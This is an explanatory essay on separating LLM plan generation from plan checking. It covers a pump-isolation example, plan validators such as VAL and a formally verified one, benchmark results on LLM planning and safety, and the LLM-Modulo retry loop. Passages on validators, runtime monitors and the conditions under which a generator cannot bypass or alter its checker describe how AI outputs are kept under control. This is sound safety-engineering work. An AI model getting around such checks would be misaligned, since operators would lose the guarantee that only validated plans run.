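# Separating plan generation from plan checking in language-model systems for high-stakes use, and the evidence needed to deploy them

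## Plans, checks and the reason for keeping them apart

In language-model planning systems for high-stakes use, one component, the generator, proposes a plan, and other components decide whether it may go ahead. The generator is a language model, a program fitted to enormous amounts of text so that it can continue any text it receives, one fragment at a time. After further training it follows instructions, and current models can write a maintenance procedure, a tax return or a list of moves for a robot, often correctly. But nothing in how a model produces text guarantees that a plan is correct, and a wrong plan can read as fluently as a right one.

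Research on planning is much older than language models. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace it to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. In 1971, the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, a program that produced plans for Shakey, an early mobile robot. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), now the usual notation for planning problems, still uses the STRIPS way of describing actions. The aim is to describe the world plainly enough for a program to work out how each action would change it.

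### Plans and validity

Suppose a crew has to repair a pump. To reach the inside, they must stop the pump, close the inlet valve, close the outlet valve, drain the liquid and open the casing. Opening the casing too early sprays the crew with the liquid, so the site has one rule, which is that the crew may open the casing only when both valves are closed and the pump is drained.

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The pump example uses five facts: stopped, inlet closed, outlet closed, drained and casing open. None of them holds at the start, because the pump is running and full, with its inlet and outlet open and its casing closed. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is whatever should hold at the end, in this case "casing open". The formal description of states and actions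 is the *domain model*.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| stop pump | none | stopped |
| close inlet | stopped | inlet closed |
| close outlet | stopped | outlet closed |
| drain | stopped | drained |
| open casing | stopped | casing open |

None of the five makes a fact false. A sixth action, "reopen inlet", would: it would delete "inlet closed" from the state.

In symbols, a planning problem has a set of facts $F$, a set of actions, an initial state $I \subseteq F$ and a goal $G \subseteq F$. Each action $a$ carries three sets of facts: $pre(a)$, its preconditions; $add(a)$, the facts it makes true; and $del(a)$, the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in a state $s$ when $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it turns $s$ into

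$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. It starts in state $s_0 = I$, and each action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i = \gamma(s_{i-1}, a_i)$. The plan is *valid* when every action is applicable in the state where it happens ($pre(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}$ for every $i$) and the final state meets the goal ($G \subseteq s_n$).

The formula above deletes facts first and then adds them, as does *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018). Aiello and Georgievski add first and then delete. Anyone writing a checker has to choose between these orders, because a fact that an action both adds and deletes ends up true under the first and false under the second.

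The definition has a bigger gap for safety purposes. The two-step plan "stop pump, open casing" is valid because both actions are applicable and the casing ends up open. Preconditions describe what can happen, and a fitter can open the casing of a full pump. The site's rule belongs in a second document, the *specification*, which states what a plan must achieve and what it must never do. Writing the rule into the preconditions of "open casing" would give the same verdicts here, but keeping it separate lets a safety engineer review what the site permits without reading a description of how the plant behaves.

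The five actions have 120 possible orders. In 24 of them, "stop pump" comes first, so every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal. Of those 24, only the six that end with "open casing" also obey the rule.

The invented model omits the following parts of real isolation work. The British safety regulator HSE publishes a guidance book on isolating plant that covers draining and venting, among other topics. *Energy Isolation*, a practice guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), tells crews to check that the isolation valves are locked and to try starting the equipment to prove that the power is off. For hot or hazardous materials, it calls for "double block and bleed", two closed valves with a vented gap between them.

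### Why checking is easier than planning

To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state, looks up the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves to the next action. For the pump, that means five look-ups, a test of the rule when the casing opens and a check of the goal. A planner has to find the sequence, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each step, so five actions give 3,125 possible sequences of length five. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where "load" alone has 45 million variants. Two load steps in a row allow about two quadrillion combinations, but checking any one of them takes only two look-ups.

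Complexity theory gives firmer evidence for the gap. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) recounts Bylander's 1994 proof that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the known general methods can take exponential time on them. Checking a given plan takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the plan, but plans can be long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves, and a checker has to replay every one. These are worst-case results, and Aiello and Georgievski warn against reading too much into them, since practical planners manage by using heuristics to guide the search.

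A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it always finds a plan when one exists. Neither property is worth much alone. For example, a planner that never returns anything is sound. A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it encodes. A checker that rejects everything is also sound, so the share of good plans it rejects needs measuring too.

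*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system split this way gets its soundness from its external checkers, while its completeness depends on whether the language model ever proposes a suitable candidate. A poor generator leaves the pump shut and the crew waiting, whereas an unsound checker may approve a plan that gets somebody hurt. The paper also argues that language models cannot plan by themselves, but the case for the split requires only that the generator is sometimes wrong and that nobody can tell in advance when.

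Being able to inspect the checker also matters. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, judged it much easier to show that a planner's output is correct than to show that the planner is. They were writing about conventional planning software, whose source code engineers can at least read. A language model instead has billions of numerical parameters. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the same reason for building a separate plan validator: it should be simple software, easier to inspect than the planner and so less likely to contain mistakes.

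A plan checker can itself be wrong. VAL is the standard tool for checking plans written in PDDL. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report that it had checked several thousand plans for an international planning competition. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could accept incorrect plans. It confused a fact about two objects named OA and OB with a fact about two others named O and AOB, because both pairs of names run together as OAOB. In a plant, the same error could lead a checker to treat valve 1 on line 12 as closed because valve 11 on line 2 is closed. Running VAL on the competition's benchmark problems had not exposed the bug.

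To address this, they wrote the definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then proved that their own validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets that definition. The definition took 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, and the validator ran at comparable speed. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the input files, so users still have to trust that part. "Sound" is therefore a claim that someone has to establish for each particular program.

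Checkers also become less simple as the domain model grows richer. Abdulaziz and Koller warn that the validator itself becomes complicated once actions have durations and overlap. Howey and colleagues show how quickly this happens with quantities that change continuously. Suppose $t^4 - 3t + 1$ must stay above zero while $t$ runs from 0 to 3. The expression equals 1 and 73 at the two ends, so a checker that tested only the ends would accept, even though the expression equals −1 at $t = 1$. A sound checker has to reason about the whole curve, so replaying a list of steps is no longer enough.

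### Right by the rules, or the right rules

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means checking whether a product meets its written requirements, from *validation*. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines validation as checking whether the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For plans, verification means checking whether the plan satisfies the written rules, and validation means checking whether those are the right rules.

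Planning researchers use "validation" and "verification" inconsistently. Howey and colleagues call VAL a plan validation tool, although it checks plans against written rules, and Cesta and colleagues call the same program a plan verification tool. "Validation" became the usual term, so a *validator* performs what an engineer would call verification.

The pump example shows why the difference matters. A validator correctly accepts the plan "stop pump, drain, close inlet, close outlet, open casing", because every precondition holds and the model lists both valves as closed and the pump as drained when the casing opens. In the plant, though, the inlet is still open after draining, so liquid could run back in and be trapped when the valves close. Four of the six plans that pass the rule have this fault, because they drain before both valves are closed. The domain model cannot represent the refilling,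 since classical planning assumes that nothing changes except through an action. Making "inlet closed" and "outlet closed" preconditions of "drain" is an easy fix once someone who knows pumps has noticed the problem, but checking plans against the original model would not have revealed it.

Cesta and colleagues warn that errors in the domain model yield plans that are correct for the model and useless in the real world. Their own system planned operations for the Mars Express spacecraft. Its domain model lacked the constraint that maintenance windows had to fall between two and five orbits apart, which a specially written part of the planner enforced instead. A validator built from the domain model alone would not have caught a violation.

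### Where the separation is worth its cost

Building a domain model, a specification and a validator takes expert time, which may not be worthwhile for a holiday itinerary. In *high-stakes* settings, a mistake can do irreversible harm, so even rare errors matter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which language models choose actions, gives as examples a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment and a collision. If a generator gets 999 in 1,000 isolation plans right and a company isolates 5,000 pumps a year, the company should still expect to give its crews about five bad plans annually.

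Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, argue that an independently verified check keeps invalid plans from being executed, however often the language model produces them. So for the errors that the check's rules cover, safety no longer depends on the model's error rate.

A setting is *logic-bound* when fixed rules decide what is right. A mathematical proof, for example, either follows from its axioms or it doesn't. Much of tax law and many insurance policies work similarly once the facts are settled, although words like "reasonable" still call for judgement. Chess puzzles are logic-bound but low-stakes, while deciding whom to treat first after an accident is high-stakes but only partly governed by written rules. Separating planning from checking has most to offer in settings that are both logic-bound and high-stakes. In high-stakes work without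 complete rules, the plan still needs checking, but some of the available checkers will be fallible.

### From request to execution

Before the first request arrives, engineers write the domain model and the site's standing rules, and the operator builds an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for this use. Suppose a supervisor then types that a pump is leaking at the seal and needs repair. A person or program must translate that sentence into a goal and an initial state. The validator uses these and the standing rules to check the plan, so every later check can miss a mistake in the translation.

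The generator receives the request with the list of permitted actions and returns a plan. The validator replays the plan. If a step fails, the validator reports which one and why, and the generator tries again. If it reaches the retry limit, the task goes to a person.

A plan that passes may still raise questions the written rules do not cover, such as whether the crew has enough time to finish before the shift ends. The system can refer these questions to other *checkers*: a *judge*, which is a language model that assesses the plan; a simulator, which predicts what the plan would do; or a human reviewer. All of them make mistakes. A checker's *false-acceptance rate* is the share of bad plans it accepts, and its *false-rejection rate* is the share of good plans it rejects.

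The system may also attach a *confidence score* to the plan, an estimate of its chance of success. The score is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of plans scored 0.8 succeed. A *decision rule* then determines, from the verdicts, the score and the severity of each kind of mistake, whether to execute the plan, check it further or ask a person.

Once execution starts, a *monitor* compares what is happening with the plan's assumptions. Suppose the system commands the inlet valve to close and a sensor still reads it as open. The plan was valid, but its assumption about the valve does not hold. The monitor blocks "open casing" and hands control to a *fallback*, a simpler and well-understood behaviour. In this case, the fallback leaves the pump stopped with its casing shut and calls a technician. Samani and Atkeson add that the switch must come early enough for the fallback to prevent the violation,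 which here means before the casing bolts are removed.

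## How often language models produce valid plans unaided

A system depends less on its checkers when its generator is right more often, though even a valid plan can be dangerous. In 2023, language models rarely produced valid plans unaided. Today's stronger models can match or beat classical planners on competition problems, but they still fail on many of them.

### The early tests

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) established the standard way to measure how often models produce valid plans. Its prompt lists the permitted actions and rules in plain English, gives a solved example and poses a new problem. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and a validator replays it. Seven further tests cover related skills, such as predicting the result of a sequence of actions or replanning after an unexpected change.

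Blocksworld, one of the PlanBench domains, is a standard exercise in which a single hand moves blocks, one at a time, between stacks and a table. In one example, OpenAI's model GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It unnecessarily moved the red block to the table first, taking six steps when four were enough. The plan still counts as a success because a valid plan doesn't have to be short.

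In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that only about 3% of the plans from GPT-3-era models were valid. In a later paper of the same title, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues found that GPT-4's plans were valid about 12% of the time on average across their domains. GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, which had five blocks or fewer. When the researchers gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, 39 produced a valid plan.

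The researchers also disguised the names, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The rules stayed the same, so the change would not affect a classical planner. GPT-4 solved one of 600 problems, and none when the names were random strings. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching familiar patterns.

### Frontier models against classical planners

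In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test and got a very different result. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

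Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, a common baseline planner. GPT-3.5 solved none.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches around allergies | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
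| Floortile: paint a floor pattern with robots | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic: carry lift passengers | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary vehicles | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |
| Total (360) | 245 | 231 | 205 | 234 |

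A lead of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, is too small to rank the two. They also fail differently, which the totals don't show. A sound planner that runs out of time returns nothing, so it is clear that there is no plan, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues dealt with this by discarding every plan that VAL rejected.

When random strings replaced all names, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 tasks solved to 231, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. Recognizing the domains doesn't seem to have helped Gemini much. Its reasoning text regularly identified four of them (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, but it lost seven tasks in those four and seven in the other four. Gemini may instead be working through the steps of each plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*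 (2026) found that the reasoning text of an earlier version, Gemini 3 Pro, grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as one would expect from a model that works this way.

Weaker models still depend heavily on meaningful names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced more and more of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, fell from 27 valid plans to 16. It attempted every problem at every level of replacement, so the drop came entirely from faulty plans. This could matter in an industrial plant, where labels are often codes that mean little to an outsider.

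The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, an open model in the same comparison, solved 157 tasks but needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A company that has written a domain model for its validator can also give it to a classical planner, which is probably the better choice for problems like Rovers or Miconic. Language models have the advantage when the request is in ordinary language or the search is too large for the planner.

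In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a search too large for classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems in Grippers, where a robot with two hands carries objects between rooms. The better of two classical planners solved 22 in Blocksworld and 31 in Grippers. However, the study used problems chosen to overwhelm classical planners and limited each run to five minutes.

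In the same paper, problems with explicit safety rules were much harder for GPT-5 Nano, a small model. Its success rate was 94% in Grippers but 18% in Blocksworld and 20% in Ferry, where a boat moves cars between locations. An open model with 14 billion parameters started at 2% or less in all four of the paper's domains. After training on validated plans, with a validator scoring its further attempts, it reached 88% to 100%. Small models can evidently learn to plan well in a domain, but a company can't assume that one will plan well without such training.

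### Acting step by step, and problems with no solution

All the results so far concern complete plans written before any action is taken. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared this "offline" planning with "online" work, in which the model chooses one action at a time. They ran 1,800 episodes on 50 tasks, including managing hospital beds and assigning traffic to computer servers. The language models read each task in plain language, while a hidden PDDL model checked whether each action was possible. Online, a language model could look up the current state at any time, but one impossible action ended the episode.

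The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All four are several generations old, and none was trained in long reasoning. They chose such models because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for them. The scores probably understate what current models can do, since GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks and GPT-5 solved 205.

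GPT-4o had the best results in both settings. It solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) offline, when prompted to reason first, and 16 of 40 online. The online setting didn't force this drop, since a model could have looked up the whole task in four calls, written a complete plan and executed it with calls to spare. But only 7% of the models' actions followed a fresh check of the state, and about two-thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Having the same model critique each step did not help.

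Newer models also struggle when they act step by step. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on fewer than 30% of the hard cases, and models tended to go in loops after a wrong turn. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on visual puzzles, such as untangling ropes or rotating pipe segments until they connect. It solved 82% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the classical planners on PDDL, solved 4% overall. These puzzles test reading a picture as well as planning, so the scores don't measure planning alone, but they show that a model can do well on one kind of planning problem and badly on another.

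Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten tasks that had no solution. In one, they had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes, or 9%. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also cite an earlier test of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. This limited evidence suggests that reasoning helps somewhat.

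For high-stakes work I would count this as the most worrying of the results.

Suppose the pump's outlet valve has seized open. No acceptable plan exists under the site's rule, so the right answer is to stop and call someone. A generator that nearly always offers a plan may well propose "stop pump, close inlet, drain, open casing". That plan meets every precondition in the domain model, so only the separate rule about the valves would prevent it from reaching the crew.

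### Valid plans that cause harm

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured how often models produce plans that achieve the goal but are unsafe. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 robot tasks, each with a hazard. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps the knife from the child. The researchers tell the model that a child is near the table, but give only the validator the rule that makes the table dangerous.

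A plan is *feasible* in their terms if it is valid by the domain model, and *safe* if it is feasible and also triggers no danger. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a feasible plan and $S$ the share with a safe one, then

$$\text{safety precision} = \frac{S}{F},$$

the share of working plans that are also safe.

The evaluation covered 23 models available in late 2025 and 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a feasible plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but between 28% and 29% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, produced feasible plans for 99.5% of tasks. It had the highest safety precision (the share of feasible plans that are safe) at 81.4%, which means nearly one in five of its feasible plans would have caused harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning produced feasible plans for 99.3% of tasks, but its safety precision was 56.7%. Claude Sonnet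 4.5 had the lowest safety precision of the five strongest planners, at 48.2%.

Planning skill and danger avoidance also improve at different rates. To measure them separately, Zhang and colleagues replayed each plan as if every precondition held and counted how many plans still triggered no danger. Feasible plans rose from 0.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for one with 405 billion, while this measure of danger avoidance rose only from 41% to 52%. The larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans were feasible.

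These percentages are not accident rates, because every task contains a hazard and the researchers picked the harder tasks because other models had failed on them. A language model also wrote the tasks, although human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks. However, real workplaces are more cluttered than the task descriptions, and adding irrelevant actions to 50 tasks cut the share of safe plans by an average of 19 percentage points.

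A validator that used only the domain model would accept all of these dangerous plans. DESPITE can catch them because someone specified each danger in advance.

### Why a good average is not enough

Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is no longer true in general. There is still a case for a separate checker, because a crew has to act on one plan, and a success rate across many problems doesn't show whether that plan is valid.

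Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 68% across the competition domains, but it solved every Spanner task and barely a third of the Rovers tasks. An engineer with a new domain doesn't know in advance whether it will be more like Spanner or Rovers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two separate planning abilities, which respond differently to model size and to step-by-step reasoning, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that both have improved.

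A perfect score on 48 problems doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is $p$ and the test problems are independent, it solves all 48 with probability $(1-p)^{48}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 6%. GPT-5.2's perfect score in Blocksworld is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, which would give a company that isolates 5,000 pumps a year about 300 bad plans. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the model would have to solve about 3,000 problems like the company's own without a failure.

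Even then, the company would not know which of the year's plans were bad. A validator can check the specific plan the crew is about to follow. Corrêa and colleagues likewise needed a validator, VAL, to check each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers before they could count its 245 successes.

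## The loop in which a model proposes and a validator decides

When a validator rejects a plan, the system can give up, call a person or ask the model for another plan. Kambhampati and colleagues built their LLM-Modulo design around asking the model again. They adapted the name from SAT Modulo Theories, a technique in which a general logic solver works with specialised programs that each handle one kind of constraint.

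### One round of the loop

1. A prompt gives the model the request, the permitted actions and the format for the answer.
2. The model returns a candidate plan.
3. A converter rewrites the plan in the notation that each checker reads. A language model can do this too.
4. Each checker tests the plan and either accepts it or returns the faults it found.
5. If there are faults, a controller combines them into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
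6. The loop ends when the checkers accept a plan, or when the attempts reach a fixed budget and the system returns nothing.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from travel planning. A user wanted three days in Myrtle Beach for $1,400, and the small model GPT-4o-mini proposed an itinerary. The checkers found that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the third day's breakfast did not match any restaurant in the data. The next prompt contained the original request, the failed itinerary and those two faults.

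The design has two kinds of checker. *Hard* checkers test correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether the trip stays within budget. *Soft* checkers assess qualities such as style and fit with the user's preferences, and Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to judge these. Since every plan must also pass the hard checkers, a mistaken soft checker can waste an attempt or let through an awkward plan, but it cannot release a plan that breaks a rule encoded in the hard checkers. The guarantee described below does not cover a requirement that only a language model checks, such as whether a crew can finish before the shift ends.

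Experts help build the domain model once, and users clarify each request at the start, but people stay out of the inner loop. Kambhampati and colleagues give two reasons for not having people write the follow-up prompts. It would take too much of their time, and a person who knows the answer may unknowingly steer the model towards it, as questioners did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Neither reason rules out having a person review the finished plan.

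Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner is far more efficient where it works. They argue for the loop on the grounds that checkers are easier to combine than planners. An engineer can add a budget checker without changing the valve checker, whereas a planner needs the whole problem written in one formal language. They compare the loop to NASA mission planning, where each specialist can at best say that they have no objection to a plan.

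Researchers have since used the name "LLM-modulo" for other designs. *SokoBench* (2026) uses it for a design in which the model writes a formal problem and a classical planner solves it. If the planner is sound, its plan is correct for the problem the model wrote, which may differ from the user's problem.

### The validator's algorithm

For classical planning, the hard checker is a short program:

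```
state = initial facts
for each action in the plan:
    if the domain model has no such action: reject
    if a precondition is missing from state: reject
    if a rule forbids the action in this state: reject
    state = (state minus deleted facts) plus added facts
if a goal fact is missing from state: reject
accept
```

For example, plan A drains the pump before opening the casing, and plan B opens the casing first.

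| Step | Plan A | Result | Plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop pump | adds "stopped" | stop pump | adds "stopped" |
| 2 | close inlet | adds "inlet closed" | close inlet | adds "inlet closed" |
| 3 | close outlet | adds "outlet closed" | close outlet | adds "outlet closed" |
| 4 | drain | adds "drained" | open casing | rule broken: "drained" is missing |
| 5 | open casing | rule holds; adds "casing open" | drain | never reached |
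| End | | goal holds: accept | | reject |

Plan B meets every precondition and fails only because it breaks the site's rule. The validator can report that step 4 opens the casing before the pump is drained, and the model then needs only to swap the last two steps.

Howey and colleagues extended VAL to suggest repairs as well as report faults, because they were using it in a space operations project where people wrote the plans. They submitted a plan, read VAL's advice and tried again, following the same loop about twenty years earlier with a person in place of the model.

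A validator can also crash. Abdulaziz and Lammich found correct plans that made VAL crash and others that left a second validator, INVAL, running forever. A safe loop therefore treats a crash or a timeout as a rejection.

### What the loop guarantees

Let $R$ be the set of plans that obey the encoded rules and $A$ the set that the validator accepts. The validator is sound when $A \subseteq R$. The loop releases only plans in $A$, so if the validator is sound, every plan the loop releases obeys the encoded rules.

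This argument does not depend on the generator. It holds whether the generator is GPT-3, a random string generator or an adversarial model that proposes dangerous plans, and however many attempts it gets. A bad generator makes the loop slower and leaves more requests without a plan, but the validator still rejects every plan that breaks the encoded rules. If the validator sometimes accepted bad plans, each extra attempt would be another chance for one to be accepted.

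The guarantee holds only if no plan can be executed without passing the validator, the generator cannot alter the validator, and the plan that people or machines carry out is the one the validator checked. The last condition is easy to break. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that the reasoning model o1-preview did not always keep to the required format, so they had a second language model translate its plans into PDDL for checking. If a plant used this method, its crew would have to follow the translated plan, because the validator would not have checked the original.

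There are three things the loop does not guarantee. The first is that it will find a plan, since the generator may never propose a valid one. Running out of attempts does not prove that the task is impossible. The loop still helps with impossible tasks, which unaided models handle badly. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution, it wrote a full plan for 54 and returned an empty plan for 19. A sound validator would reject all 73. The crew with the seized valve would then lose only some time while the model used up its attempts, before someone was called.

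The loop also does not guarantee a good plan. In one of Gundawar and colleagues' tasks, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Apart from a format check, the only checker tested whether each meeting was feasible, so a plan to meet just one friend would pass. The pump validator would similarly accept a plan that closes and reopens the inlet six times before the real work starts. Engineers can turn some of these concerns into hard rules, such as a maximum number of steps.

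And the loop does not guarantee that the rules are right, which depends on the people who write them.

### How often the loop finds a plan

Gundawar and colleagues ran the main evaluation of LLM-Modulo in 2024. They used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with budgets and other constraints, and three tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan: planning 1,600 multi-city trips with fixed dates and limited flights, planning 1,000 days of meetings with friends, and solving 1,000 calendar problems. Each model had up to ten rounds.

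| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calendar Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.43% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

GPT-4o made the largest gain, rising from 3.43% to 40% on Trip Planning. This is not typical, as the other eleven gains range from 6 to 27 percentage points. GPT-4o also started from an oddly low score, below that of the smaller model in its family, so I suspect that many of its first answers shared an easily corrected fault. The loop did little for the hardest trips. Of 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from solving none to solving six.

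On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o alone produced 15 correct itineraries and 165 faulty ones, with no indication of which were correct. In the loop, it produced 43 correct itineraries and returned no plan for the other 137 requests. For high-stakes work, the main reason to use the loop is to replace wrong plans with refusals, although a system that refuses three requests in four would need many staff to handle them.

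These results come from nearly ideal conditions, because the programs that checked the model's answers were the same ones the benchmarks used to score them. Few real sites have rules as complete as those in the benchmarks. Even here, the calendar checker rejected some good schedules because it recognised only one correct answer per problem, although some problems had several, and the researchers had to rewrite it.

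Stronger generators gain more. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in the loop on five hard sets of problems:

| Problems | Alone | In the loop | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 steps or more | 24% | 98% | 7 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | 7 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Ten-city trips | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |

Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, started at 1% on the same Blocksworld problems and reached only 10%. The loop multiplies whatever ability the generator has.

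The loop also multiplies the total cost. The TravelPlanner run cost $68 without the loop and $432 with it, though the cost per correct itinerary hardly changed, at a little under $4. A cheap model with many attempts can sometimes beat an expensive one. On Calendar Scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70. Prices have fallen a lot since then, but the comparison is still worth making before paying for the largest model.

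### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 15$, that is 99.95%. By this formula, even a mediocre generator is nearly certain to succeed eventually.

An experiment by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, shows how far off the formula can be. They gave GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, without feedback, until a sound checker accepted an answer. They used 100 problems in each of four domains: the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour; Blocksworld; and Mystery Blocksworld, the version with disguised names.

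| Domain | One attempt | 15 attempts, formula | 15 attempts, actual | 25 attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 99.95% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% |

The main reason is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 40%, but it will never solve more than half the problems, however many times it retries. If problem $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the expected share solved within $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$. This is never more than $1-(1-\bar{p})^k$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$, and it is much less when many of the $p_i$ are near zero. A benchmark's average success rate is therefore a poor guide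 to how many retries a particular request will need.

Attempts at a single problem can also depend on each other. If the prompt is ambiguous, the model may misread it the same way each time. Gundawar and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. An unchanged prompt then tends to produce the same answer, so any variety has to come from changes to the prompt. Feedback is meant to prevent this repetition, but a prompt full of failed plans may also bias the model toward similar ones.

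The Blocksworld row can help an engineer set a retry limit. Raising the limit from one attempt to 15 solved 28 more problems, and raising it from 15 to 25 solved only four more. After 15 failures, this generator probably can't handle the request, and it makes sense to call a person or try a different method.

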